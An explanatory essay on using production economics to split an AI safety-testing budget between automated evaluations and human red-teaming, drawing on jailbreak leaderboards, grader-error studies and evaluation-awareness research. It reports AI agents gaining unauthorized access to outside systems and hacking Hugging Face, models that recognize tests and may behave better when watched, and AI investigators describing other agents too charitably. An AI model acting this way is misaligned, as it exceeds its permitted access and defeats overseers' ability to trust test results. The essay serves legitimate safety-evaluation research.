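# Dividing a Fixed AI Safety-Testing Budget Between Automated Evaluations and Human Red-Teamers: the Isoquant-Isocost Approach

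## The economic model and the two kinds of testing

Before a company releases a new AI model, it usually tests whether the model will do harmful things, such as helping someone break into a computer network, and whether users can get around its safeguards. Software does some of this testing and people do the rest, so a developer or outside evaluator with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on each. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers now get days with a model instead of weeks, and that benchmarks good enough to probe a model's hacking skills are becoming too expensive to build.

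A factory can make the same number of cars with many workers and few machines, or the reverse. Economists use the theory of production as a standard way to find the cheapest mix. The same approach applies to safety testing, where the two inputs are automated evaluation and human red-teaming, and the output is assurance, meaning how strongly the test results support a stated safety claim about the model.

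### The two inputs

An automated evaluation is a safety test that software runs and scores. The simplest form is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and its natural unit is one pass through the set. Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations, comes with more than 100 such sets, according to Longterm Wiki. A second form is the AI attacker, a model that writes prompts or takes actions to make a system fail. Its unit is a run, meaning one attempt from start to finish. *AIRTBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models attack AI systems, reports an average cost per run of $6.70 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $0.13 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A third form is the auditing agent, which has a less specific task. It starts from a concern about a model's behavior, invents situations that might bring that behavior out, talks to the model at length and writes up the results, so the sensible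 unit is a completed audit.

Human red-teaming means people deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a company's own red team from outsiders, who may be subject experts, academic groups, specialist firms or members of the public competing for bounties. For staff and contracted experts, the obvious unit of red-teaming is a day of work. Bounty work is hard to measure in days because the company pays for valid findings and doesn't know how many hours they took.

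The unit of human red-teaming needs careful definition because "red-teaming sessions" vary widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found time allowances ranging from 30 minutes to two weeks. Some exercises also capped the length of each message or gave no points to attacks that took too many turns. A more useful unit is a day's work by a tester with stated skill and stated access to the model, which can be priced and compared.

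The two inputs also overlap in practice. When OpenAI tested its image generator DALL-E 3, human testers found gaps in its defenses, and the company had GPT-4 generate many more prompts from theirs. A GPT-4 classifier then helped check whether the system refused or safely rewrote them. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as a way to get repeatable, cheaper tests out of expensive human work. Part of what a day of red-teaming produces may therefore be used months later, in the automated tests of the next model. The basic economic model covers only one release and omits that later value, so it probably undervalues human work a little.

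### Isoquants and isocost lines

A is the number of units of automated evaluation, H is the number of units of human red-teaming, and F(A, H) is the assurance they produce together. On a graph with A on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis, every point is a mix of the two. An isoquant is a curve joining all the mixes that yield the same assurance. Isoquants further from the origin represent more assurance, and no two cross, because the mix at the crossing would have to yield two different amounts of assurance.

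The marginal product of an input is the assurance gained by adding one more unit of it while holding the other input fixed. MP_A is the marginal product of automated evaluation, and MP_H is that of human red-teaming. Marginal product normally falls as testing continues because testers find the easy failures first. Jalote and Vishal's *Optimal Resource Allocation for the Quality Control Process* includes this effect in a model of ordinary software testing, where the average effort of removing a defect rises with the share of defects already removed.

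Now move a short way along an isoquant, adding a little A and giving up a little H. Assurance has not changed, so the gain and the loss cancel:

MP_A × dA + MP_H × dH = 0, which gives −dH/dA = MP_A / MP_H.

The left side of the second equation is the steepness of the isoquant. Economists call this the marginal rate of technical substitution, which is how much human red-teaming the tester can give up for one more unit of automated evaluation without changing the level of assurance.

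Costs give a second set of lines. If a unit of automated evaluation costs p_A, a unit of human red-teaming costs p_H and the budget is B, then the mixes that use up the budget satisfy p_A × A + p_H × H = B. These mixes form a straight line, called an isocost line, whose steepness is p_A / p_H.

### The tangency condition

Suppose, using invented numbers, that at some split of the budget one more batch of automated tests costs $200 and adds 0.1 points of assurance, while one more red-teaming day costs $1,000 and adds 0.8 points. Cancelling five batches would lose about 0.5 points and free $1,000, enough for a red-teaming day that adds 0.8 points. The switch gains about 0.3 points at no extra cost, so the original split was not the best one.

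The same argument works at any split where a dollar adds more on one side than on the other. As money moves, the marginal product of the growing input falls and that of the shrinking one rises, and the gains run out when

MP_A / p_A = MP_H / p_H.

This is the tangency condition, which can be rearranged as MP_A / MP_H = p_A / p_H. It means that the isoquant and the isocost line have the same slope where they meet. In the invented example, one batch could replace an eighth of a red-teaming day, but its price would buy a fifth of a day. The curves therefore crossed, and the same budget could have reached a higher isoquant.

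An evaluator might instead start from a required level of assurance and look for the cheapest way to reach it. The condition turns out to be the same. To maximize F(A, H) on a budget B, attach a multiplier λ to the budget and set the derivatives to zero:

MP_A = λ × p_A and MP_H = λ × p_H.

To minimize cost for a required assurance Q, attach a multiplier μ to the requirement:

p_A = μ × MP_A and p_H = μ × MP_H.

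Dividing one equation by the other removes the multiplier and leaves MP_A / MP_H = p_A / p_H in both cases. The multiplier λ is the extra assurance gained from one more dollar of budget, and μ, which equals 1/λ at the same point, is the cost of one more unit of assurance.

The two problems also have the same optimal mix, provided Q is the highest assurance that B can buy. If a cheaper mix reached Q, the money left over would buy more testing and raise assurance above Q, so Q would not be the highest assurance B could buy. Jalote and Vishal set up both versions for software quality control, one with a fixed effort and one with a fixed quality goal, and call them duals.

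### What the rule assumes

The derivation involved moving small sums between automated evaluations and human red-teaming, so it requires that both can be bought in small amounts. Red-teaming does not meet this requirement when a firm sells it only as a two-week engagement.

The model also assumed constant prices, with the hundredth unit costing the same as the first. But specialists in fields such as virology are scarce, and the tenth may well charge more than the second. Redefining p_H as the cost of the next unit fixes this. Prices can also be uncertain. In *AIRTBench*, failed runs cost from about ten cents to $133, so an average price is a good guide to the cost of a thousand runs but a poor guide to the cost of a dozen.

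A more serious assumption is that F is known. Assurance depends on the failures that testing has missed, and nobody can count those the way a car factory counts its cars.

Finally, the isoquants have to be convex, meaning bowed toward the origin, so that a blend of two equally good mixes is at least as good as either. Assurance isoquants might have this shape if software and people tend to miss different failures. If isoquants bow the other way, the point of tangency is the worst split on the budget line, and the best split is at one end. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) divides a budget between making an AI system less likely to fail and making its failures less likely to cause harm. It concludes that the best split equalizes the reduction in expected loss per dollar. But the only formal condition it states is that spending lowers each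 probability, which does not guarantee convexity. Suppose the whole budget would halve either probability, and half the budget would cut either by a quarter. An even split satisfies the paper's equation but leaves 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of the original risk, while spending everything on one side leaves 50%.

### How easily one input replaces the other

Isoquants can take two extreme shapes. The first is a straight line, which occurs when the inputs are perfect substitutes. For example, a batch of automated tests might always provide as much assurance as an eighth of a red-teaming day, however much of each the tester already has. The tangency condition then almost never holds, and the tester should spend the whole budget on whichever input gives more assurance per dollar, which economists call a corner solution. If both inputs give exactly the same assurance per dollar, every split of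 the budget works equally well.

At the other extreme, the inputs work only in fixed proportions. For example, every 100 attack transcripts might need a day of expert reading before they count as evidence. Adding only transcripts or only reading time would then produce no more evidence. The isoquants are right angles, so the best mix is at the corner whatever the prices are. The condition does not apply there because the curve has no single slope at that point.

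The elasticity of substitution measures where a real case falls between these extremes. It is the percentage change in the ratio H/A, moving along an isoquant, divided by the percentage change in the marginal rate of technical substitution, MP_A / MP_H. Straight isoquants have an infinite elasticity and right-angled ones have an elasticity of zero. At the best mix the marginal rate equals the price ratio, so the elasticity also measures how strongly the mix should respond to a change in relative prices. If automated tests become cheaper and the elasticity is above one, their share of the budget should rise. If the elasticity is exactly one, the shares should stay the same. If it is below one, the human share should rise, even though the tester runs more automated tests per red-teaming day than before.

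Work on grading AI outputs supplies a case that one can solve exactly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) looks for the cheapest combination of human labels and automated judge decisions that measures an AI system's performance with a given precision. The variance of the estimate has the form a/n_H + d/n_J, where n_H is the number of human labels, n_J the number of judge decisions, and a and d are constants. Holding the variance fixed traces out an isoquant. Setting its slope equal to the price ratio gives

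n_J / n_H = √( (d/a) × (c_H/c_J) ),

where c_H and c_J are the costs of a label and a decision. The square root means an elasticity of one half. If judge decisions become four times cheaper, the evaluator should use twice as many per human label, and spending on the judge falls to half its former size relative to spending on people. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule for dividing a budget between cheap scores and expensive labels. Both papers are about measuring a known quantity precisely. Searching for failures that nobody has seen yet is a different job, and its elasticity could be quite different.

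### What a fixed budget means

The isocost line assumes that the total budget is fixed in advance and that money can move freely between the two inputs. The second assumption is often doubtful. In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a June 2026 essay from Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris asks when it is useful to think in terms of a "safety budget", defined broadly as the amount of usefulness a developer will give up for safety. Shlegeris argues that the concept works when the developer chooses the measures that reduce risk most per unit of usefulness lost. This would happen if the developer took the risks seriously but was racing a competitor, or if it granted safety-minded staff concessions up to some total and let them choose which. The concept works badly when the pressure comes from regulators, the public or outside assessors with other ideas about what counts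 as safe, because the company then spends on whatever satisfies them and has no general fund to allocate.

The same goes for the testing budget. If managers would pay for a public bounty because customers like bounties, but would not spend the same amount on computing, the tester has two separate budgets and cannot move money between them. If a regulator requires two weeks of outside red-teaming, the allocation rule applies only to the money left after paying for it.

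Deadlines cause a related difficulty. *Optimal stopping*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that good evaluations are getting longer and more expensive while release cycles leave less time to run them. If time runs out before money, equalizing assurance per dollar is the wrong target, and the model needs a second constraint for time. AISI had also found that evaluations with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate what the most advanced AI agents can do. Reducing the compute per run to fit more runs into the budget may therefore make each run a worse measure of an agent's capabilities.

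### Precedents

Software engineers faced a version of this choice two decades ago. *Economic perspectives in test automation* (Ramler and Wolfmaier, 2006) proposed balancing automated and manual testing by opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the same resources could have bought. A simpler calculation treats the two methods as rival ways of doing the same test, and favors automation once the test will run often enough to make automating it cheaper than repeating it by hand. Under a fixed budget, however, an hour spent automating one check is an hour not spent exploring something else by hand, so the two hours should be compared by what each would find. At the best split, moving an hour from either method to the other would gain nothing, which is the tangency condition. The analogy with AI is loose in one respect, because automated software tests mostly confirm that old features still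 work, while an AI attacker searches for new failures.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have applied the tangency rule to AI safety testing by drawing isoquants for automated evaluation and human red-teaming and using them to divide a fixed budget. Some work comes close. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) fixes a computing budget for red-teaming and forecasts whether an attacker model that needs little compute or one that needs more will make better use of it, but both attackers are automated and the whole budget goes to one of them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how someone paying for both AI agents and people should switch from one to the other at the point where their marginal returns are equal, but it covers task performance rather than safety testing.

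The closest work is Majumdar and Chavan's *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026). In their model, a defender can buy automated testing, human red-teaming and faster repair after an attack, and an attacker sees what the defender has bought before deciding how hard to search. The defender has no fixed budget and minimizes the sum of spending and expected losses. Each unit of automated testing adds a constant amount to the rate at which the defender discovers vulnerabilities, and so does each unit of human red-teaming. The two are therefore perfect substitutes, and the defender should buy whichever costs less per unit of discovery.

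*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues, by contrast, that red-teaming relies on human expertise and that automation should complement it. That view rules out treating people as more expensive software, but it does not establish how curved the isoquants are. Majumdar and Chavan's paper also gives a reason to doubt that the isoquants are straight. Earlier in the paper, they give each method its own chance of finding each attack and observe that the methods have their own strengths and blind spots, but the economic section replaces this variation with a single discovery rate. If the model kept the variation, a human tester who costs more per discovery could still be worth hiring to find the attacks that software almost never finds.

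## Choosing a measure of assurance

A tester has to decide how to measure assurance before drawing isoquants. The same results can make human skill look far more valuable on one measure than on another.

For example, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the nonprofit FAR.AI collected 67 techniques for jailbreaking a model, which means getting past its safeguards (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Software combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer combined them by hand into another 500. The team ran all 1,500 against leading models and used software to grade the answers. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

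### Failures found and success rates

The simplest measure is the number of failures found. Against Grok 4.5, 63 (6%) of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 (77%) of the red-teamer's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 18 (2%) and 231 (46%). A tester who counts failures would therefore pay a lot for the red-teamer.

But the red-teamer mostly succeeded in the same places as the software. Across ten combinations of model and subject area, the two sets of success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Timm and colleagues conclude that expert choice improved attacks on known weak points but did not uncover new kinds. The red-teamer was limited to the same 67 techniques, though, so the experiment could not show what a person free to use others would have discovered.

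Counting also rewards near-duplicates, because once someone has found a working attack, software can cheaply produce variations on it. A stricter definition of a find helps a little. CSET (2024), a technology policy center at Georgetown University, describes a red-teaming contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in which entrants had to show that a prompt was statistically likely to produce bad output, rather than that it had done so once.

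The attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, corrects for the number of attempts but depends on what counts as one. If every prompt counts, a person who tries a few promising attacks scores well. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard evaluations call an attack successful if a grader flags any of its outputs. That definition favors software, which may try 10,000 times on one request. Under either definition, a tester can raise the rate by repeating an attack that already works, and may lower it by finding a new but unreliable kind of failure.

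### Coverage

Coverage is the severity-weighted probability that testing would have found a failure that is present. To calculate it, a tester sorts possible failures into failure classes, each containing failures that a given method finds at about the same rate. If class k has a share w_k of the total severity, and the planned testing would find a failure in that class with probability q_k, then

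C = w_1 × q_1 + w_2 × q_2 + … , with the weights adding up to one.

Finding the same failure twice adds nothing to coverage (C). Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two equally severe classes of failure, and a batch of automated tests has a 90% chance of finding a failure in the first and a 10% chance in the second. Coverage is 50%. A second, independent batch would raise the two chances to 99% and 19%, and coverage to 59%. If the same money instead bought red-teaming with a 50% chance of finding a failure in the second class and no chance in the first, the chance for the second class would rise to 55%, and coverage to about 73%.

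Coverage is a good measure for dividing a budget because it favors whichever method finds what the other misses. But it is hard to estimate, because the weights are matters of judgment and the probabilities have to include failures that nobody has found yet.

### An upper bound on the failure rate

A developer may instead want to say that the model fails at most so often. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in ordinary use, and a tester draws n inputs independently and at random from that use. The chance that all n tests come back clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

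(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1% by the rule of three, because a model with a higher failure rate would pass all 3,000 less than one time in twenty. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that handles a million conversations a day would still have 1,000 failures a day.

Under this measure, assurance grows with the number of clean tests, which heavily favors automation. A person who holds 50 test conversations a day would need 60 working days to reach 3,000. Even then the formula would not apply, because red-teamers choose their inputs rather than drawing them at random.

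A bound on the failure rate from random testing doesn't hold against attackers, because they choose their inputs. Suppose one input in ten million gets past a model's safeguards. A tester who tries 3,000 random inputs will almost certainly see no failures, and will correctly report a failure rate below 0.1%. But an attacker who finds the input that works can send it repeatedly and share it with others, and the failure rate across their attempts may be close to 100%.

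FAR.AI's techniques can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. None of the 1,000 combinations tested at random was a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of all the combinations might still work, which is 300,000 attacks, and an attacker needs only one. None of the red-teamer's 500 attacks worked on these two models either. That is useful evidence about skilled attackers, but the rule of three can't take it into account because it applies only to random samples.

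### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Random testing cannot support very strong claims even when nobody is attacking. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered software such as aircraft controls, where a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They asked what a tester should believe after running a program for t₀ hours without a failure. For a tester who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the program runs for another t hours without failing is

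t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A thousand clean hours of testing therefore give even odds that the next thousand hours will also be clean. Even odds of a billion clean hours would require a billion clean hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. Running many copies of the program at once would shorten the wait but would not reduce the amount of computing.

A tester who already has good reasons to trust a program needs to test it less, but most of the tester's confidence then comes from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the tester wants to conclude that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand hours. The tester can reach that conclusion only by more or less believing it before the tests begin.

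For an AI developer worried about rare catastrophes, this means that random tests with no failures stop being worth their price long before they rule out a catastrophe. More of the assurance has to come from targeted searches, or from safeguards that limit the damage when the model fails. Littlewood and Strigini point to British nuclear guidelines, which never allowed safety-critical software to be credited with a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 per demand. They connect this limit with the practice of adding separate, redundant safety mechanisms.

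### The cost of a successful attack

FAR.AI's leaderboard ranks models by how much money an attacker must spend to find a universal jailbreak. Unlike the rule of three, this measure accounts for adversaries. The simple version divides the cost of the random search by the number of jailbreaks found, which gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A more careful version imagines an attacker who goes through candidate attacks in random order. The attacker tries each one on eight harmful requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. Survivors go through a test of about 100 requests, and the attacker stops at the first that passes. The expected cost is roughly

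price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works.

The formula raises the last number if the working attacks are near-copies, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten different ideas. In four of the subject areas, the cost was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model had a universal jailbreak in biology.

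Where FAR.AI found no jailbreak, it reports a cost of more than $14,200, a bound that again comes from the rule of three. When none of N candidates works, the rule uses three successes as the upper limit, so an attacker would have to try at least N/3 candidates on average. The reported figure is therefore about a third of the cost of putting every candidate through the attacker's procedure. It depends on the size of FAR.AI's test as well as on the model, and it is the same for Grok 4.5 in biology as for Claude Fable 5. The figure is a lower bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay less.

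Measuring assurance by attack cost favors testers who can find the cheapest successful attack, often skilled people. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the random search needed about 56 candidates per universal jailbreak and the red-teamer about two. However, FAR.AI's prices exclude the red-teamer's pay and attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can work better against well-defended models but cost more to run. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also warns that the prices assume an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools and are not market prices.

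When the tests find no failures, the measure's bound is a fraction of their cost, so more expensive tests raise it even if they are no better at finding failures. A developer that used this measure to divide its budget could therefore improve its score by overpaying for tests.

### The value of evidence to a release decision

A developer tests a model partly to decide whether to release it. Economists value the evidence from testing as the expected payoff from deciding with it minus the expected payoff from deciding without it. Suppose that releasing a safe model gains 10, releasing an unsafe one loses 50, and the chance that the model is unsafe is 10%. Releasing it untested has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If the tests catch an unsafe model with probability C and never raise a false alarm, and the developer cancels the release whenever the tests catch a problem, the expected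 payoff rises to 4 + 5C, so the evidence is worth 5C.

In this case, the value of evidence ranks testing mixes in the same order as coverage does, provided C is the same probability in both. The two measures can rank mixes differently when people act on results only if they cross some threshold.

By this standard, a test whose result cannot change any decision is worthless, however many failures it finds. The measure favors whichever method, automated or human, can answer a question that is still open. Automated tests lose value when models get too good at them. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk from automated AI research at "low" but with less confidence, and its best task-based tests no longer distinguished stronger models from weaker ones.

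Evidence can also change a developer's judgment of risk without changing its decision to release a model. In a September 2026 system card, the document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low because of a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests. It still released the models, so evidence from the incidents had little value for that decision, although it could affect safeguards and later releases.

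### Fixing failures and claiming that few remain

Testing has two purposes that people often conflate. One is to find failures so that developers can fix them, and the other is to support a claim that few failures remain. After DEF CON, CSET was still asking what red-teaming measures and whether its aim is to identify and mitigate failures.

The same find can help with fixing and hurt the claim. In Littlewood and Strigini's model, a tester who sees x failures in t₀ hours should expect a failure rate of

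(a + x) / (b + t₀),

where a and b describe the tester's beliefs beforehand. Take a = 1 and b = 100 hours, so that the tester starts out expecting one failure per 100 hours. After 900 clean hours, the expected rate is one per 1,000 hours. If one failure turns up in those 900 hours, it is one per 500. The developer now has something to fix, and twice as much reason to worry about what else is there.

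Fixing the failure does not automatically restore the claim, because the repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that only a long run without trouble from the repair can show that it has not. Repairs also bring diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

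A team that mainly wants to fix things should therefore count distinct, serious failures. A team that wants to support a claim should aim for high coverage and hope for a clean result. If the chance of a serious failure was p before testing, then after a clean result with coverage C it is

p × (1 − C) / (1 − p × C).

If the chance starts at 50%, coverage of 80% reduces it to 17%, and coverage of 90% reduces it to 9%. Coverage is also the more practical measure because a tester can estimate it from the plan alone, while the number of failures found is known only after the money is spent.

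### Ranking and scale

All these measures are hard to quantify, but drawing isoquants requires only a ranking of mixes from worse to better, because each isoquant joins mixes that are equally good. It does not matter whether a mix scores 0.6 or 60, or whether it is twice as good as another.

To see why, replace F with a new measure G = g(F), where g is any smooth function that rises with F. The chain rule multiplies both marginal products by g′(F), which cancels out of their ratio. The slope of the isoquant at every point and the tangency condition are therefore unchanged. The isoquants' convexity also depends only on the ranking.

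Diminishing returns do depend on the scale. Suppose there is only one failure class, and coverage is

C = 1 − e^−(αA + βH),

where α and β are the rates at which automated tests and red-teaming days find failures. Each extra test adds less coverage than the one before. But every mix with the same αA + βH has the same coverage, so the isoquants are straight lines and no mixture beats a corner solution. Measuring assurance by αA + βH instead would make the diminishing returns disappear and leave every isoquant where it was.

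Conversely, isoquants can bow toward the origin without diminishing returns. If assurance were A × H, they would bow this way even though each extra automated test would add the same amount for a given H. A tester who sees diminishing returns in both methods therefore cannot conclude from that alone that a mixture is best.

This makes the task easier than Littlewood and Strigini implied when they considered how to divide effort between analyzing software and running it. They argued that managers could not choose rationally, let alone optimize, without a quantitative model of what each contributes. For a fixed budget, a reliable ranking would be enough. The developer needs a numerical scale to decide how large the budget should be, or to average over several guesses about how well the methods work.

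Even a reliable ranking is hard to get. When Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind their cost formula, the median cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from $285 to $3,300, but the order of the models never changed. The order of subject areas was less stable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that cyber was Grok 4.5's cheapest area to break by the simple average, at $24. By the more careful formula, cyber was the most expensive of the four areas that broke, at $206. A tester choosing where to search next would reach opposite conclusions depending on the formula. Dividing a budget requires a ranking of testing mixes, and nobody has tried most of them.

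### Errors by automated graders

Most automated tests rely on software to decide whether an answer is harmful, and the choice of grader can greatly change the result. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four graders on the same 596 answers, about 45% of which people had judged harmful. Gao's figures imply an attack success rate of 53% with one grader, a classifier trained for the job, and 3% with another, a small general-purpose model that caught only 6% of the harmful answers. Larger general-purpose models may do much better.

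If a grader catches a fraction s of real failures, and its misses are random, then n clean tests count as only s × n in the rule of three. Red-teamers at FAR.AI labeled 600 answers by hand and found that their automated grader missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. With that grader, 3,000 clean tests would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.13% instead of 0.1%. With the weakest of Gao's graders, the bound would be 1.7%.

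Misses may also be concentrated in one area. FAR.AI's grader missed a third of the jailbreaks in biology but only 11% in cyber. If it missed a third of every biology attack's successes, an attack that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because the same grader counted ten biology jailbreaks as universal against the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber would be.

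False alarms inflate the number of failures found. Schwinn and colleagues collected human labels for 6,642 answers that an automated grader had flagged as harmful, and people judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. At that rate, a reviewer must read four or five flagged answers to confirm one real failure, and this reading is part of the cost of automated testing. False alarms add most to the reported success rates of attacks that make thousands of attempts. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for grader error.

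Adding more graders did not solve the problem, since they were sometimes unanimous and wrong. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four more graders did little better than chance. But Schwinn and colleagues labeled only answers that a first grader had flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that are easy to grade, so their result applies to the hard cases. FAR.AI's grader, which agreed with people on 89% of a broader sample, gives a better idea of ordinary performance.

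Software can also miss things before any grading starts. In 2026 Anthropic used an AI agent to help scan about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and identified three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The company later came across transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth incident among them.

### Models that recognize a test

A clean result also gives less assurance if the model behaved well because it recognized the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of each of six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. It scored above 0.7 for every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. A set of notes titled *Evaluation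 Awareness* reports that Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity suggested it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral tests.

It is less clear whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to mention a test. The model then became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. However, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% depending on the apparent context. It also cites a finding that models' statements about being tested have little effect on what they do.

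But those statements may be a poor guide. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them behave more safely even when they never mention a test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

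When a model can recognize that it is being tested, this weakens safety claims more than it hinders the search for failures. A jailbreak found in a test still matters because an attacker can send the same prompt. But if a model declines a chance to sabotage its developer's research during a test, the tester cannot tell whether it would also decline when it thought nobody was checking. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the tests cannot distinguish a model that is merely sensitive to the style of test prompts from one that behaves well strategically. To argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage, Anthropic therefore also had to claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment, as METR (2026) records in its review.

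The loss can be small or total. Suppose a model recognizes 29% of tests at random and always behaves well in those. Then 3,000 clean tests count as 2,130, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.14%. If the grader also misses 23.6% of failures, the bound rises to 0.18%. But if the model recognizes every test for a certain failure class, more tests of the same kind won't improve coverage of that class.

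The money would then be better spent on making the scenarios more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures how realistic its scenarios are by checking whether models mention a test unprompted, and whether they can tell test transcripts from real ones when asked. It is unclear whether models recognize automated evaluations or human red-teamers more often. A person can talk to a model as an ordinary user would, but a person pressing for instructions to make a nerve agent may also look like a tester.

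## Pricing automated and human testing

To draw an isocost line, a tester needs to know what one more unit of each input costs. The model provider's bill and the red-teamer's pay leave out much of this cost. In a note on measuring AI agents, METR recommends counting every cost, including the cost of running experiments.

### What an automated test costs

The price of a batch of automated tests has four parts:

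p_A = u + e + g + f × r.

Here u is the cost of running the models, including any AI attacker. The cost of engineers' time spent preparing the batch and repairing broken runs is e, and the cost of automated grading is g. The grader flags f answers, and a person checks each one at a cost of r. p_A excludes the one-off cost of building the tests because running another batch does not add to it, although that cost can affect whether automation is worth starting.

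The $200 batch in the earlier invented example might include $60 for running the models, $50 for 20 minutes of an engineer's time at $150 an hour, and $10 for grading. The remaining $80 would pay a specialist, at the same hourly rate, to spend two minutes on each of the 16 answers the grader flags. People would therefore account for $130 of the automated batch's price. If the grader flagged twice as many answers, the batch would cost $280.

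When AI agents do long tasks, model usage can cost more than human labor. The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest users of agents use more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day, the units of text that providers charge for. Eight hours of human work at $150 an hour would cost $1,200.

A 2026 investigation of OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had a similar balance of costs. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators were two METR staff members and a Redwood Research contractor, who used AI to analyze the huge volume of transcripts. Semafor puts their model usage over six days on site at the equivalent of $400,000. If all three people worked eight hours a day at $150 an hour, their labor cost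 $21,600, about a twentieth as much.

Humans also had to check the AI analysis, because METR found that its agents sometimes described the agents they were investigating too charitably. In *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) reports that the researchers warned that relying on AI could weaken the investigation.

OpenAI gave METR the $400,000 in credits for free. An evaluator with free credits and a fixed staff budget should keep running models until another run adds almost nothing. For the developer, the price of a run is the value of whatever else its computers could have been doing.

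OpenAI's own investigation of the incident shows how large a computing bill can be. It used 3 million hours on GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that outside experts valued this at $4 million to $15 million, or $1.33 to $5 an hour, and Fortune's best guess was $7 million. OpenAI's agents had looked at more than 7 billion logs by then, so the $7 million estimate works out to about a tenth of a cent per log. Human reviewers spending one minute on each log at $150 an hour would have cost far more, at $2.50 per log or $17.5 billion in total.

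### Comparing hourly rates

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave hourly costs for AI and human researchers doing related work. The task was to devise training methods that reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, and the project paid people $150 an hour.

The $4 covers only the use of the AI researcher. Each method also needed about 30 minutes of training on a GPU, which costs extra. Anthropic included training in the price of an earlier experiment, in which 800 hours of automated research cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The two experiments used different tasks, so training may not explain the whole difference. The human rate is 38 times the $4 figure but only seven times the $22 figure, so the slope of a tester's isocost line would depend heavily on which figure they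 used.

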